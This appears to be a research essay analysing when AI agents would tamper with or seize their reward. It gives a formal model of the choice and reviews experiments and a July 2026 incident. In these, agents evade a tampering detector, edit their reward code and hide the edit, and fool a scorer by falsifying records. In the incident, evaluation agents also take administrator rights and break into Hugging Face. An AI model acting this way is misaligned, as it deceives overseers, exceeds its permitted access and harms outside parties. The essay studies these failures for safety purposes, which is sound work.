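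*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) studies a smaller world, a grid where an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The designers want diamonds, but the initial reward function mistakenly rewards rocks. If the agent walks past the user, the user corrects the error. The agent can also step on tiles that change the reward function directly. An ordinary optimal agent sets the function to reward both rocks and diamonds, then collects both.

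Everitt and colleagues also describe agents that judge future outcomes by their present reward function, so they gain nothing by rewriting it. One version foresees that a correction would change its later behaviour, so it avoids the user and keeps collecting rocks. Another ignores this effect, accepts the correction and collects diamonds. The motive to tamper therefore depends on the agent's design as well as on how capable it is. Cohen objects that an agent with a fixed reward function could still take control of the observations that feed into it. Everitt and colleagues treat that as a separate problem with its own solutions, which Cohen considers unworkable because they require a perfect model of the environment.

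Everitt and colleagues trace the causal paths from an agent's actions to its reward. This method can rule out a motive to tamper but can't establish that one exists. They expect such motives to matter mainly for systems capable enough to act on them.

### When seizure pays

A simple model shows how delay and risk affect the choice. Suppose honest work earns r per step forever. A seizure plan takes d steps to prepare, during which the agent earns c per step. If the plan succeeds, which happens with probability q, the agent then earns the maximum of 1 per step forever. If it fails, the agent earns nothing from then on. Each step of delay multiplies the value of a reward by a discount factor g, which is below 1.

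The total values of the two choices are

honest work: r/(1 − g)

seizure: [c(1 − g^d) + g^d·q]/(1 − g).

Multiplying both by 1 − g and rearranging shows that seizure pays when

g^d (q − c) > r − c.

The right side is the reward the agent gives up at each step of preparation. The left side is the expected gain per step after the attempt, reduced by the delay. The table gives the longest worthwhile preparation when q = 0.95.

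| Honest reward r | Reward during preparation c | g = 0.99 | g = 0.999 | g = 0.9999 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0 | 5 steps | 54 steps | 540 steps |
| 0.5 | 0 | 63 steps | 641 steps | 6,418 steps |
| 0.9 | 0.85 | 68 steps | 692 steps | 6,931 steps |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | any length | any length | any length |

An agent that does well at its job and must stop working to prepare has little reason to attempt a long plan. At g = 0.99, a plan is worthwhile only if it takes at most five steps. If the agent can prepare while doing nearly all of its normal work, as in the third row, a plan more than ten times as long can be worthwhile.

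If the agent gives up no reward while preparing, c equals r and the right side of the inequality is zero. The discount factor then drops out, and seizure is the better plan whenever q is greater than r. Impatience is therefore a weak safeguard against an agent that can prepare in the background.

Limiting the length of each attempt has a similar effect. Without discounting, if r = 0.9, q = 0.95 and c = 0, the plan is worth choosing in a 1,000-step attempt only if preparation takes at most 52 steps. If the agent loses no reward while preparing, the limit helps only by ending the attempt before the plan is complete. Cohen suggests short planning horizons and physical containment as ways to make one of his assumptions fail. He has also designed an agent that works in a closed room with its operator until the attempt ends.

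### How failure and insecure control change the choice

The result depends on what happens after a failed attempt. The model assumes that people shut the agent down or stop rewarding it. With r = 0.9, the agent can gain at most 0.1 per step by succeeding but loses 0.9 by failing, so the attempt is worthwhile only if its chance of success is above 90 percent. If nobody notices a failed attempt and the agent returns to honest work, failing doesn't reduce its later reward. If preparation doesn't reduce its reward either, any chance of success makes the attempt worthwhile.

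The cap on reward also affects whether seizure is worthwhile. If the agent could set its reward to 100 per step instead of 1, a success probability of just over 0.9 percent would be enough to justify seizure when preparation does not reduce its reward. With q = 0.95, c = 0 and g = 0.99, the longest worthwhile preparation would rise from 5 steps to 463. A developer can remove much of the gain from seizure by capping the reward that the learning algorithm accepts, in a place the agent cannot reach.

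The agent must also keep control of its reward. Suppose that after a successful seizure, people have a one-in-1,000 chance at each step of regaining control and stopping all reward. With g = 0.999, this halves the value of success, so a plan with a 95 percent chance of working is worth about as much as one with a 47.5 percent chance of permanent control. An agent that earns 0.9 honestly would do better to keep working. Even if preparation took no time, the chance of losing control would have to be below about one in 18,000 per step for seizure to be the better choice.

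Under this argument, a strong planner would behave so extremely partly because a small theft of reward that people can easily reverse is worth little over a long horizon. The valuable plan includes a defence against everyone who might reverse the theft. LawZero, a research organisation that lists Cohen among its people, describes his result as agents outcompeting humans for resources to secure their control. Defending against reversal makes the plan longer, so a limited planner is less likely to find it or carry it out.

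A more capable system also has less to gain from seizing its reward. If greater capability raises its honest reward from 0.9 to 0.99, the required chance of success rises to 99 percent. Capability probably also raises q, the actual chance of success. The simple model doesn't show whether q or the required chance will rise faster, and the answer may differ between a system that writes short programs and one that runs a data centre.

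### How search cost grows with the length of a plan

An agent cannot choose a plan that its search never reaches. If the agent has b possible actions at each step and only one sequence of d actions works, blind search needs about b^d trials on average to find it. By the 3/p rule, the agent needs about three times as many trials for a 95 percent chance of finding that sequence.

If each step has b options, doubling the search budget extends the reachable depth by log 2/log b steps. That is one extra step when b is two and 0.3 of a step when b is ten, so with ten options a million-fold increase in computing power adds only six steps. There are 10^20 possible 20-step plans with ten options per step, far too many to try one by one.

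Learned skills reduce the number of candidate plans. A person planning a journey thinks about catching a train, not about each footstep. Suppose a system has ten skills of five actions each, and four of them in the right order complete the 20-step plan. The search then covers 10^4 candidates instead of 10^20.

This saving assumes that the ten skills include the ones the plan needs. There are 10^5 possible sequences of five actions. If the system treated every one as a skill, it would again have (10^5)^4 = 10^20 candidates and save nothing. With a library of 1,000 skills, it would have 10^12 candidates. Abstraction therefore helps because the system already knows which sequences are useful. Knowledge from other sources also narrows the search. If a system can rule out eight of the ten options at every step, the 20-step plan has only about a million candidates.

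Many ordinary exploits need no such help because each partial step earns some reward. With ten options per step and a reward for each correct step, a 20-step exploit takes about 200 trials on average to find. Most plans to seize the reward lack this guidance because their early steps leave the score unchanged or lower it. An exception would be a plan in which each stage raises the score a little. For example, an agent with limited access to the grading software could change a few marks and later gain wider access. Such a plan would be much easier to learn, but people would also have more chances to notice it.

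### Why trial and error is not enough

An agent can try storing test answers thousands of times until the method works, but it can hardly make that many attempts to take over a data centre, because people would notice an early failure and repair the weakness. Cohen similarly argues that an agent's scheme must stay undetectable until people can no longer stop it. The agent would have to do most of the search inside its own model of the world, where failure has no consequences, and then succeed on perhaps the first real attempt.

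A planner may find a plan but not choose it, because a plan that works in its model may fail in reality. Suppose that each of 20 steps works as predicted with probability s if the earlier ones did. The plan then succeeds with probability s^20, which is 67 percent for s = 0.98, 82 percent for s = 0.99 and 90.5 percent for s = 0.995. If honest work earns 0.9 and preparation doesn't reduce the reward, seizure is worthwhile only at the last of these values. A 100-step plan needs a reliability of about 99.9 percent per step to be worthwhile.

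The same calculation suggests how monitoring can deter a limited planner. If a monitor has a 2 percent chance of catching each of 20 steps, a plan with no other weaknesses succeeds 67 percent of the time, which is too low for the planner to choose it. Cohen expects human approval of each action to add almost no safety against a dangerously advanced agent, because such an agent would need to make its actions look innocent anyway. That may be right for agents that advanced, but a weaker agent that can't reliably hide its intentions would face a risk of being caught that grows with every step.

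An agent also has to estimate its own chance of success. A weak planner may overestimate that chance and attempt seizure when a better-informed planner would not. The inequality identifies the choice with the higher expected reward, but a system with a poor model of the world may choose differently.

### Power-seeking without optimal planning

In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, Turner and Tadepalli (2022) give a reason to expect similar behaviour from planners that are far from optimal. They consider a simplified Pac-Man game that ends when the character dies to a ghost, reaches a cherry or reaches an apple. The values 10, 5 and 0 can be assigned to these three endings in six ways. Death has the highest value in two of these assignments, and survival leads to the best ending in the other four.

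The result depends on a property called retargetability, not on the agent choosing the best ending. Suppose that whenever a setting of the agent's goals makes it choose from group A, rearranging that setting in n ways makes it choose from group B instead. If all these rearranged settings are different, at least n times as many settings lead to B as to A. Turner and Tadepalli show that agents choosing at random, or according to an arbitrary number, can also meet the condition, but an agent that always chooses death cannot. They argue that stronger training methods will be easier to retarget, so the tendency should grow with capability.

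The theorem still cannot show that a limited planner will seize its reward. It counts possible goals, but training does not produce all of them equally often. In the Pac-Man example, seeking power means staying alive to keep more options open, which is much easier than gaining permanent control of a reward process. The theorem's condition also requires that some change of goals would make the agent choose the larger group of outcomes. If a planner would fail to find a 20-step seizure plan whatever its goals, no change of goals can make it carry out that plan. Turner and Tadepalli's random agent picks among endings, whereas an agent that picked randomly among action sequences would almost never find the plan. Retargetability makes seizure more plausible only once a system can find such plans.

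### Quantilizers as a limit on search

A developer could deliberately keep a planner from searching that far. In *New paper* (2015), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute announced one such design, the quantilizer, by its researcher Jessica Taylor. A quantilizer starts from a trusted distribution of behaviour, such as the actions people take, and ranks this behaviour by proxy reward. It then picks at random from the top fraction f instead of taking the best option.

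The quantilizer makes any behaviour at most 1/f times as probable as it was in the trusted distribution. With f = 0.01, a seizure plan that people would produce once in 10^20 attempts would be chosen at most once in 10^18. Best-of-n with n = 100 has the same bound. The average harm under the quantilizer is also at most 100 times the average under the trusted distribution.

The limit must apply to whole plans. If a quantilizer picks each action separately from the better half, the probability of a particular 20-step sequence can rise by a factor of up to 2^20, or about a million. The trusted distribution must also be safe. If it came from a powerful planner that proposed seizing the reward once in 100 attempts, a quantilizer with f = 0.01 might choose to seize it every time.

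Cohen accepts that his argument does not apply to a quantilizer, because a quantilizer does not act fully rationally on the value of learning. He worries, however, that it would not be very capable. The same factor 1/f that limits harm also limits improvement over the trusted behaviour. If people would produce a brilliant solution only once in a million attempts, a quantilizer with f = 0.01 would produce it at most once in 10,000.

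The usual penalty on a language model's KL divergence from an earlier version of itself is a weaker limit of the same kind, since it does little to restrain very rare behaviour. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2025) identify a further problem when the earlier version is a Bayesian predictor, which weighs many explanations of the behaviour it has seen. Such a predictor has to allow for unfamiliar behaviour in unfamiliar situations, so a strong agent may find harmful behaviour there with only a small penalty.

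### Policies that never learn to want reward

Everything so far assumes that the agent chooses plans for their expected reward. Turner's *Reward is not the optimization target* disputes that assumption. Reward strengthens the behaviour that earned it, but does not automatically make the network want reward.

In Turner's example, a person trains a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. Training strengthens the processes that recognise rubbish and put it away. The robot may later learn that the button causes these changes, but it has never acted in order to get the button pressed. It may even avoid pressing the button, because it can foresee that this would replace its interest in clearing rubbish with one in the button.

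Turner also doubts that training would include a successful seizure of reward. Some theorems guarantee that reinforcement learning reaches the behaviour with the highest reward, but only if the agent tries every action often enough. A real robot that tried every action would soon destroy itself. As in the growth model for ordinary exploits, reward cannot strengthen behaviour that never occurs. Turner concedes that AIXI would seize its reward, but he considers AIXI irrelevant to the systems people train.

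One reply is that the argument covers too few systems. In 2023, Turner added a note limiting the essay to model-free policy-gradient methods, which adjust a policy directly without using a model of the world to plan. The LessWrong discussion *when is reward ever the optimization target* cites the writer Gwern, who argued that reward is the target for a much broader range of algorithms. One commenter there argues that capable agents will plan with a model of the world, and that such agents will pursue maximum reward unless their designers take great care to prevent it.

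Cohen's reply concerns tasks in which the agent must discover what earns reward. For example, an agent might play a series of new video games, 50 times each. To do well, it would have to try things, see which ones raise the reward and use what it has learned. Cohen argues that this amounts to pursuing reward deliberately, and that an agent that has learned this strategy in one setting would consider it in others. The argument is persuasive for agents that face many unfamiliar tasks and observe their rewards, but less so for a system that receives rewards only through weight updates and never sees them during the task.

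A planner may also judge its plans by a learned estimate of their value rather than by the reward itself. *Reward Function Design* explains that actor-critic systems, which train one part to act and another to evaluate, usually judge long plans this way. Training keeps the estimate close to the real reward in familiar situations, but a novel plan leads to unfamiliar ones. Seizing the reward process would be extremely unfamiliar, so the estimate for such a plan could be far too high or far too low.

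The inequality can include this objection. Let w be the value per step that the agent's own learned goals assign to successful seizure, in place of 1, and measure r and c by those goals too. Seizure then pays when

g^d (qw − c) > r − c.

If the robot cares only about clearing rubbish and seizure would end that work, w is zero and seizure is never the better plan. But an agent that doesn't want reward may still want control of the process that delivers it. Turner's essay quotes Quintin Pope's remark that an AI would probably want control of the button to stop people from changing its values in ways it would not endorse. Control might then be worth slightly more than uninterrupted work under human supervision. With r = 0.9 and w = 0.95, and if preparation sacrifices no value, the plan would need about a 95 percent chance of success to be worth choosing.

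Turner's objection weakens the case for expecting trained systems to seek reward, especially when they never observe or reason about it. It does much less to rule out that a capable planner with other long-term goals would seize its reward.

### A long flat stretch, then a steep rise

In theory, the rate at which a system discovers seizure plans should stay near zero over a wide range of capability and then rise steeply. Suppose a plan takes 120 actions, and the system chooses among ten skills at each decision and can evaluate a million candidate plans. Only the number of actions in each skill changes from row to row.

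| Actions per skill | Candidate plans | Chance of finding the plan |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10^120 | Practically zero |
| 10 | 10^12 | 0.0001% |
| 12 | 10^10 | 0.01% |
| 15 | 10^8 | 1% |
| 20 | 10^6 | 63% |
| 24 | 10^5 | Over 99.9% |

Lengthening each skill from 10 to 20 actions helps as much as a million-fold increase in the search budget. If developers only give the same planner more computing power, the discovery rate stays low for a very long time. The rate rises sharply if the added computing power also improves the system's abstractions, as larger networks and longer training may do. Ordinary exploits that reward partial progress should appear much earlier.

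The system can reach the steep part without any practice at seizing rewards. It can learn to administer servers, write software and persuade people while doing legitimate work, and it can learn about its developers from ordinary text. The same skills would shorten the search for a seizure plan. The fact that weaker systems never try to seize their reward is therefore poor evidence about much stronger ones.

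The use rate may rise later than the discovery rate, or not at all. In the example with 20 actions per skill, the plan needs six skills in a row. If honest work earns a reward of 0.9 and preparation doesn't reduce the reward, each skill must succeed about 98.3 percent of the time before the attempt has a higher expected reward than honest work. A system could therefore find the plan well before it had a reason to choose it. Better monitoring and a lasting penalty for failed attempts would widen that gap, while a low reward for honest work would narrow it. If training has given the system goals that control wouldn't help it achieve, the use rate could stay near zero even when discovery is almost certain.

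Real systems face many reward processes with different weaknesses, so the average rate of seizure across them should rise less steeply than the rate for a single plan. The point at which it rises is also uncertain, because nobody knows how many steps a workable plan would take or how much existing knowledge would shorten it. Even while the rate is too low to detect, developers could measure the abilities that drive the rise, such as how many steps a system plans reliably and how often its predictions come true.

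## What has been observed of AI systems tampering with their scoring

In most observed cases of reward tampering, researchers set up the experiment so that the agent could reach the scoring mechanism within a few actions, then recorded whether the agent tampered with it. These experiments therefore show more about whether agents use an opportunity to tamper than about how far they would search for one. To count as a reward-seizure plan, tampering must also include an attempt to keep control of the score.

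### A planner that looks six steps ahead

John Aslanides built one of the smallest examples of this kind of tampering for his thesis, *AIXIjs* (2017). The agent, a practical approximation of AIXI, walks around a grid in search of a tile that dispenses 100 points at a time. Another tile lets it alter its own sensors, which researchers call wireheading, and every reward then reads as about 10^16, the largest whole number that the software can safely store.

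The prize is so large that a one-in-a-trillion chance of reaching it is worth more than six steps of honest reward. The thesis presents this world as an illustration and does not report how often the agent took the tile or compare search budgets there. In most of the other experiments, the planner simulated 600 possible futures before each move and looked six steps ahead. With more simulations, its performance on the ordinary task approached the optimum.

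A short planning horizon also limits the search. *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Aslanides, Leike and Hutter, 2017) describes an agent that guesses where the reward is and acts on that guess for a while. If the guessed location is beyond its planning horizon, the agent does nothing useful.

The table gives a rough estimate of the chance that at least one simulation would reach the wireheading tile in a hypothetical test. It assumes that only one sequence of moves leads to the tile and that the planner chooses its simulated moves at random from the five available.

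| Distance to the tile | 600 simulations, six-step horizon | 2,000 simulations, six-step horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 3 steps | 99% | Over 99.9% |
| 4 steps | 62% | 96% |
| 5 steps | 17% | 47% |
| 6 steps | 4% | 12% |
| 7 steps | 0% | 0% |

A real grid usually offers several routes, and the agent plans again after every move, so its chances would be better than these. But the agent can't find a tile seven steps away, however many simulations it runs, until it moves closer or plans further ahead.

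Reaching the tile changes the reward permanently, but only because nobody in the grid can undo the change. The plan has no step for keeping control afterwards.

### Rewards made of blocks

*REALab* (Kumar, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) places the reward signal inside a three-dimensional simulated world. The true reward comes from collecting apples, but the agent learns from an observed reward, which is represented by the distance between two blocks. The agent can change the observed reward by pushing or carrying a block. Moving one block has a temporary effect, while moving the other corrupts every later reading in the episode.

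In *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020) trained several kinds of agent in one of these worlds. Most trained for about 100 million steps, and the standard agents trained for three times as many hours. An episode counted as tampering if the observed feedback ever differed from the true feedback by more than 10.

| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Average true reward |
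|---|---|---|
| Secure reward, for comparison | 6% | 14.8 |
| Standard reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| Standard, with a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Approval, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |

The agent with the secure reward gained nothing by moving the blocks, so its 6 percent presumably comes from accidental collisions. The standard agent went straight to the blocks and ignored the apples.

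The approval agents learn from a judgement of how good each action is in the long run. Their discount factor is 0, meaning they choose each action only for its immediate approval, so they have no reason to prepare for later tampering. They collected apples until their route took them close to a block, then picked up the block.

This comparison nearly isolates the effect of the planning horizon, but the agents also learned from different kinds of feedback. A cleaner experiment would give the same feedback to agents with discount factors of 0, 0.9 and 0.99. The standard agent's numbers are also rough, because its tampering rate varied by 20 percent across three random starts.

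The decoupled agents ask for approval of one action while carrying out another, which they choose independently. If the action they carry out moves a block, the inflated feedback goes to an unrelated action and on average reinforces nothing. Uesato and colleagues proved this for tampering that shifts all feedback by the same amount. The proof does not cover an agent that can inflate the feedback for particular actions.

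More worryingly, an agent learned to evade the tampering detector. Uesato and colleagues trained a network to recognise tampering, penalized the agent according to the network's estimate and ended the episode when the estimate passed 50 percent. The detector caught every episode with tampering by a standard agent trained without it. But an agent trained against it eventually learned to move the two blocks in small alternating steps, and it tampered without ending the episode 46 percent of the time. This took longer to learn than ordinary tampering, as expected of a rarer exploit.

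By avoiding detection, the agent kept control of its reward for longer. A seizure plan requires the same thing on a larger scale. The agent could learn to avoid detection by trial and error because each failure lost it only one episode. An agent that had to deceive its developers would have far fewer chances to practise.

### A reset action that stopped agents from learning

Tampering can damage an agent's performance without gaining it much reward. Metoyer (2026), in *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut*, trained agents on small grid tasks that involved finding a key and opening a door. The agents also received an internal reward for satisfying four simulated needs through events such as seeing something new or picking up an object. Metoyer used 1,560 training runs, or about 3 billion steps, to search for versions of this internal reward that helped agents learn.

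Metoyer then added an action that satisfied all four needs at once, with no downside. Twenty new agents trained with this action and 20 without it, each for about 2 million steps.

| Measure | Without the reset action | With the reset action |
|---|---|---|
| Agents that solved the task | 20 of 20 | 4 of 20 |
| Average success during training | 83% | 14% |
| Average internal reward per episode | 0.592 | 0.637 |

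The internal reward could not exceed about 0.64 per episode, so the reset action added less than 0.05. An agent could have earned a larger total by using it to collect the internal reward and then solving the task for the task reward. Most of the agents collected nearly all of the internal reward but never learned to solve the task.

In the last tenth of training, the reset action made up 7.9 percent of the agents' steps, compared with 14.3 percent for an agent choosing randomly among the seven actions. Overall, their behaviour remained close to random. The reset action probably gave the internal reward so easily that the reward no longer guided them towards the key and the door. Agents with no internal reward did better, averaging 29 percent success, although they started from different random seeds.

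Finding this exploit took no search, because a random agent tries each of the seven actions almost immediately. Metoyer had searched heavily earlier, when selecting the internal reward, but this gave no protection because those runs had no reset action. Selecting rewards in environments that contain known exploits might help, but only against those exploits or similar ones.

Resetting the needs gives the agent a one-time gain with a fixed maximum. Nobody tries to take the action away, so the agent does not need to defend its control.

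### A language model that edits its reward

The best-known early result with a language model comes from *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), by Denison and colleagues at Anthropic. They trained a model on a series of tasks with increasingly serious exploits, from agreeing with a user's political views to altering a checklist so that unfinished work looked complete. They then gave it a new task in which it could edit the code that calculated its reward.

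The model is usually reported to have edited its scoring code in 45 of 32,768 attempts. In 7 of those 45, it also changed tests that could have exposed the edit. A comparison model not trained on the series of tasks made no such edit in 100,000 attempts. By the 3/N rule, its true rate was probably below 0.003 percent, so the training seems to have raised the rate at least 45-fold.

A rate of 45 in 32,768 is about one in 730. A developer who tested 1,000 attempts would have about a one-in-four chance of seeing no edits, while a training run with a million rollouts would contain about 1,400. The behaviour could then spread only if the edited reward reached the weight updates and exceeded the reward for honest work, but in that case the low starting rate would offer little protection. In Prime Intellect's experiment, the word "Tuesday" spread from a similar measured frequency, though inserting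 a word is much easier than editing a reward function.

The model is now several generations old and had been directly rewarded for gaming its earlier tasks. The count is therefore evidence that milder exploits can lead to tampering, but not an estimate of how often commercial models tamper. In a few cases the model also changed the tests to hide its edit, which is a step towards keeping control, but every attempt ended soon afterwards and brought only a one-off gain.

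### The July 2026 incident

By far the largest case began in an evaluation that was not designed to study tampering. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model on ExploitGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks. In each task, an agent must use a specified weakness in a program to retrieve hidden data, called a flag, as proof that its attack worked. OpenAI had turned off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability.

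Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI examining what happened. They published their findings as METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). OpenAI gave its account in *OpenAI – Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), which also covers earlier events in training.

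| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 8 May | An agent in training receives a task that depends on files it can't reach, and tries to get around the network restrictions |
| 13 May | Agents in training begin finding notes that others have left on a shared software server |
| 26 June | Agents in an earlier ExploitGym run gain administrator rights on that server |
| 5 July | OpenAI takes the compromised server offline |
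| 8 July | Agents in a new ExploitGym run set up another message board |
| 11 July | Agents break into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data |
| 12 July | Many of the agents' runs end, and activity falls |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the attack and begins containment |

The July evaluation launched tens of thousands of agents, which OpenAI intended to keep isolated from one another. According to METR, about 1,200 of them used the message board, where they had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files by 13 July. About 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

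Within hours of the first message, the agents had worked out a general way to produce the correct flag for any task without solving it. But they expected the scorer to check how they had obtained the flag and reject it. They then looked for ways to deceive the scorer. Some worked on replacing the target programs with easier ones, some on altering the records of their own actions, and some on interfering with the grading itself. One agent coordinated much of this work and sent about a tenth of all assignments while it was active.

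The attack on Hugging Face grew out of this effort. Redwood Research reports that the agents hoped to find records of other ExploitGym runs there and learn from them how the scorer worked. Many were already confident that their task was impossible, so an honest solution would have been of little use. OpenAI puts more weight on the agents' inference that Hugging Face might host data and solutions relevant to their tasks. The two accounts are compatible, since the agents could have been looking for anything that would help them pass. METR, however, considers understanding the scorer the main motive.

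The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them extremely long, and relied heavily on AI agents to read them. METR says these agents were often unreliable and that the data missed some of the activity. Messages, transcripts and OpenAI's own investigation support the broad course of events well, but the counts of motives and message types are less certain.

### Impossible tasks and persistent agents

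Many of the agents that looked for a way to cheat were mistakenly given an impossible task, because the specified weakness could not be used to attack the program. Such an agent expects no reward from honest work, so r is 0 in the inequality for seizure plans. Any plan with some chance of success then has a higher expected reward than honest work, however long the plan takes. The incident therefore provides little evidence about an agent that can already earn 90 percent of the maximum reward honestly.

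Experiments support the idea that a lack of honest reward encourages hacking. *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) found that when models could manipulate their training environment, reward hacking declined and later returned. The return depended strongly on how scarce legitimate reward was during the decline. Likewise, the exploits planted in Lyu and colleagues' experiment took hold only on hard problems. Impossible tasks also arise outside artificial tests. OpenAI created the ones in its May training runs and in July unintentionally, and users also make requests that a system can't fulfil.

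OpenAI describes the research model that drove much of the attack as highly persistent. A persistent agent keeps working after ordinary methods fail, so in practice it searches more and tries more unusual methods. GPT-5.6 Sol, which also took part, had already cheated more often than other public models in METR's software tests. No one has published a comparison with a less persistent model on the same tasks, so the separate effect of persistence is unknown.

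OpenAI also trained the research model while the earlier message board and unintended internet access existed. If those routes helped some training attempts earn reward, training could have made later agents more likely to look for similar ones. The discovery on 8 July would then have had a much higher starting probability than in a model without this history. OpenAI's timeline makes this plausible but does not establish how much the earlier reward changed the model's behaviour.

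### Why 700 participants are not 700 independent discoveries

The formula for repeated sampling assumes that attempts are independent. But agents could use what others had discovered and shared on the message board, so the number of agents that used a method is weak evidence of how many would have found it alone.

Sharing findings also makes long plans much easier to find. Suppose a plan has three parts and each agent has a 1 percent chance of working out any one part. If 1,200 agents work alone, the chance that at least one finds all three parts is about 0.1 percent. If they share, the chance that the group finds all three is over 99.99 percent.

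The scorer gave no credit for partial progress towards a cheat, which would normally leave a search without guidance. The agents guided the search themselves by judging which partial results were promising and posting them. Redwood Research concludes that the group reached milestones that even very long-lived agents of similar ability probably could not have reached alone. This weakens one reason for expecting seizure plans to remain rare. A planner that can recognise progress doesn't need the score to rise after each step, and a group can keep a record of that progress after individual agents stop.

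The agents' decisions to join the attack are also hard to treat as independent trials. Of the 533 agents active on the board during the attack, over 90 percent quickly took part. This use rate is extremely high, but it applies to agents that had already found the board, often while looking for a way around an impossible task, and had then read messages from others urging them to help. If OpenAI launched at least 20,000 agents, the 1,200 on the board were at most about 6 percent of the total. The share of all agents that would have attacked an outside company on their own could be far lower than either percentage.

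### Whether any agent sought lasting control

The agents obtained lasting access to some machines. According to OpenAI, an agent created a permanent account on the software server after gaining administrator rights in June, and agents used that access until early July. Agents gained administrator rights on the server again towards the end of the July incident, so OpenAI's first repair had removed one way of gaining control but had not prevented another.

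The server supplied software and carried messages, but it did not calculate the agents' scores. Controlling it gave agents a way to get information and deceive the scorer. Redwood Research found that when agents reasoned about altering their transcripts, they always aimed to trick the automated scorer rather than people. The agents were trying to get a passing score on a current task, for themselves or for others on the board. The published findings describe no plan to control the scores of future tasks or to stop OpenAI from repairing the scorer.

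A full reward-seizure plan would look more like an example that Kumar and colleagues gave in 2020, in which an AI system manages a company and eventually takes over the automated tools, hardware and other assets that determine its reward. When its owners order it to shut down, it ignores them and continues to receive high rewards. Kumar and colleagues considered this scenario very distant from the systems of the time. The July agents took some similar steps, such as gaining control of computers and delegating work, but without the lasting goal.

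The agents' runs also ended before a longer plan would have helped them. Much of the activity stopped on 12 July, when many agents, including the main coordinators of the attack, reached the end of their runs. Systems that work for months and remember earlier tasks would have more reason to preserve access. The incident can't show whether these models would have pursued longer-lasting control under those conditions.

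Not every agent acted to raise its own score. Some ran experiments that risked making their own tasks unsolvable in order to produce information for the group. These agents often had little budget left when others recruited them, so they may have had little to lose, but they also had little to gain. Redwood Research attributes participation in the attack partly to a general inclination to help other agents. Turner's objection that training need not produce a desire for reward offers limited reassurance here, because agents can attack a scoring process to complete a task or help a group even if none of them values reward for its own sake.

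I would classify the incident as a long, cooperative attempt to obtain one-off gains.

 The plan had many steps and targeted the scoring process, but its known goal was to pass particular tasks.

### Whether tampering changed a score

The smaller experiments were designed so that tampering would change the reward. The block-moving agents learned from the distorted readings, and the reset action produced reward immediately. The July outcome is less straightforward because the agents misjudged the scorer.

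METR understands that OpenAI had never implemented the check on how agents obtained their flags, so the general cheat from the first few hours would have earned a passing score. Agents that considered this cheat unusable spent days trying to defeat the check.

Those later efforts had limited success. The agents built easier versions of many target programs, but the investigators never saw them substitute one for the original. About 7 percent of the transcripts examined contained false records of some actions, all on a small scale. By 13 July, the agents had not found a way to alter earlier entries, which they thought they had to do to hide their first cheat. Redwood Research's list of the group's achievements does not include any score changed by these methods.

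The agents believed the check existed, so they searched for a way around it, and that search led to the attack on Hugging Face. A real check would have blocked the simple cheat, but agents with impossible tasks would have had the same reason to keep searching. Giving them an accepted way to report that a task was impossible might have removed much of that reason, as the option to hand a problem to a person did for GPT-5 in *ImpossibleBench*.
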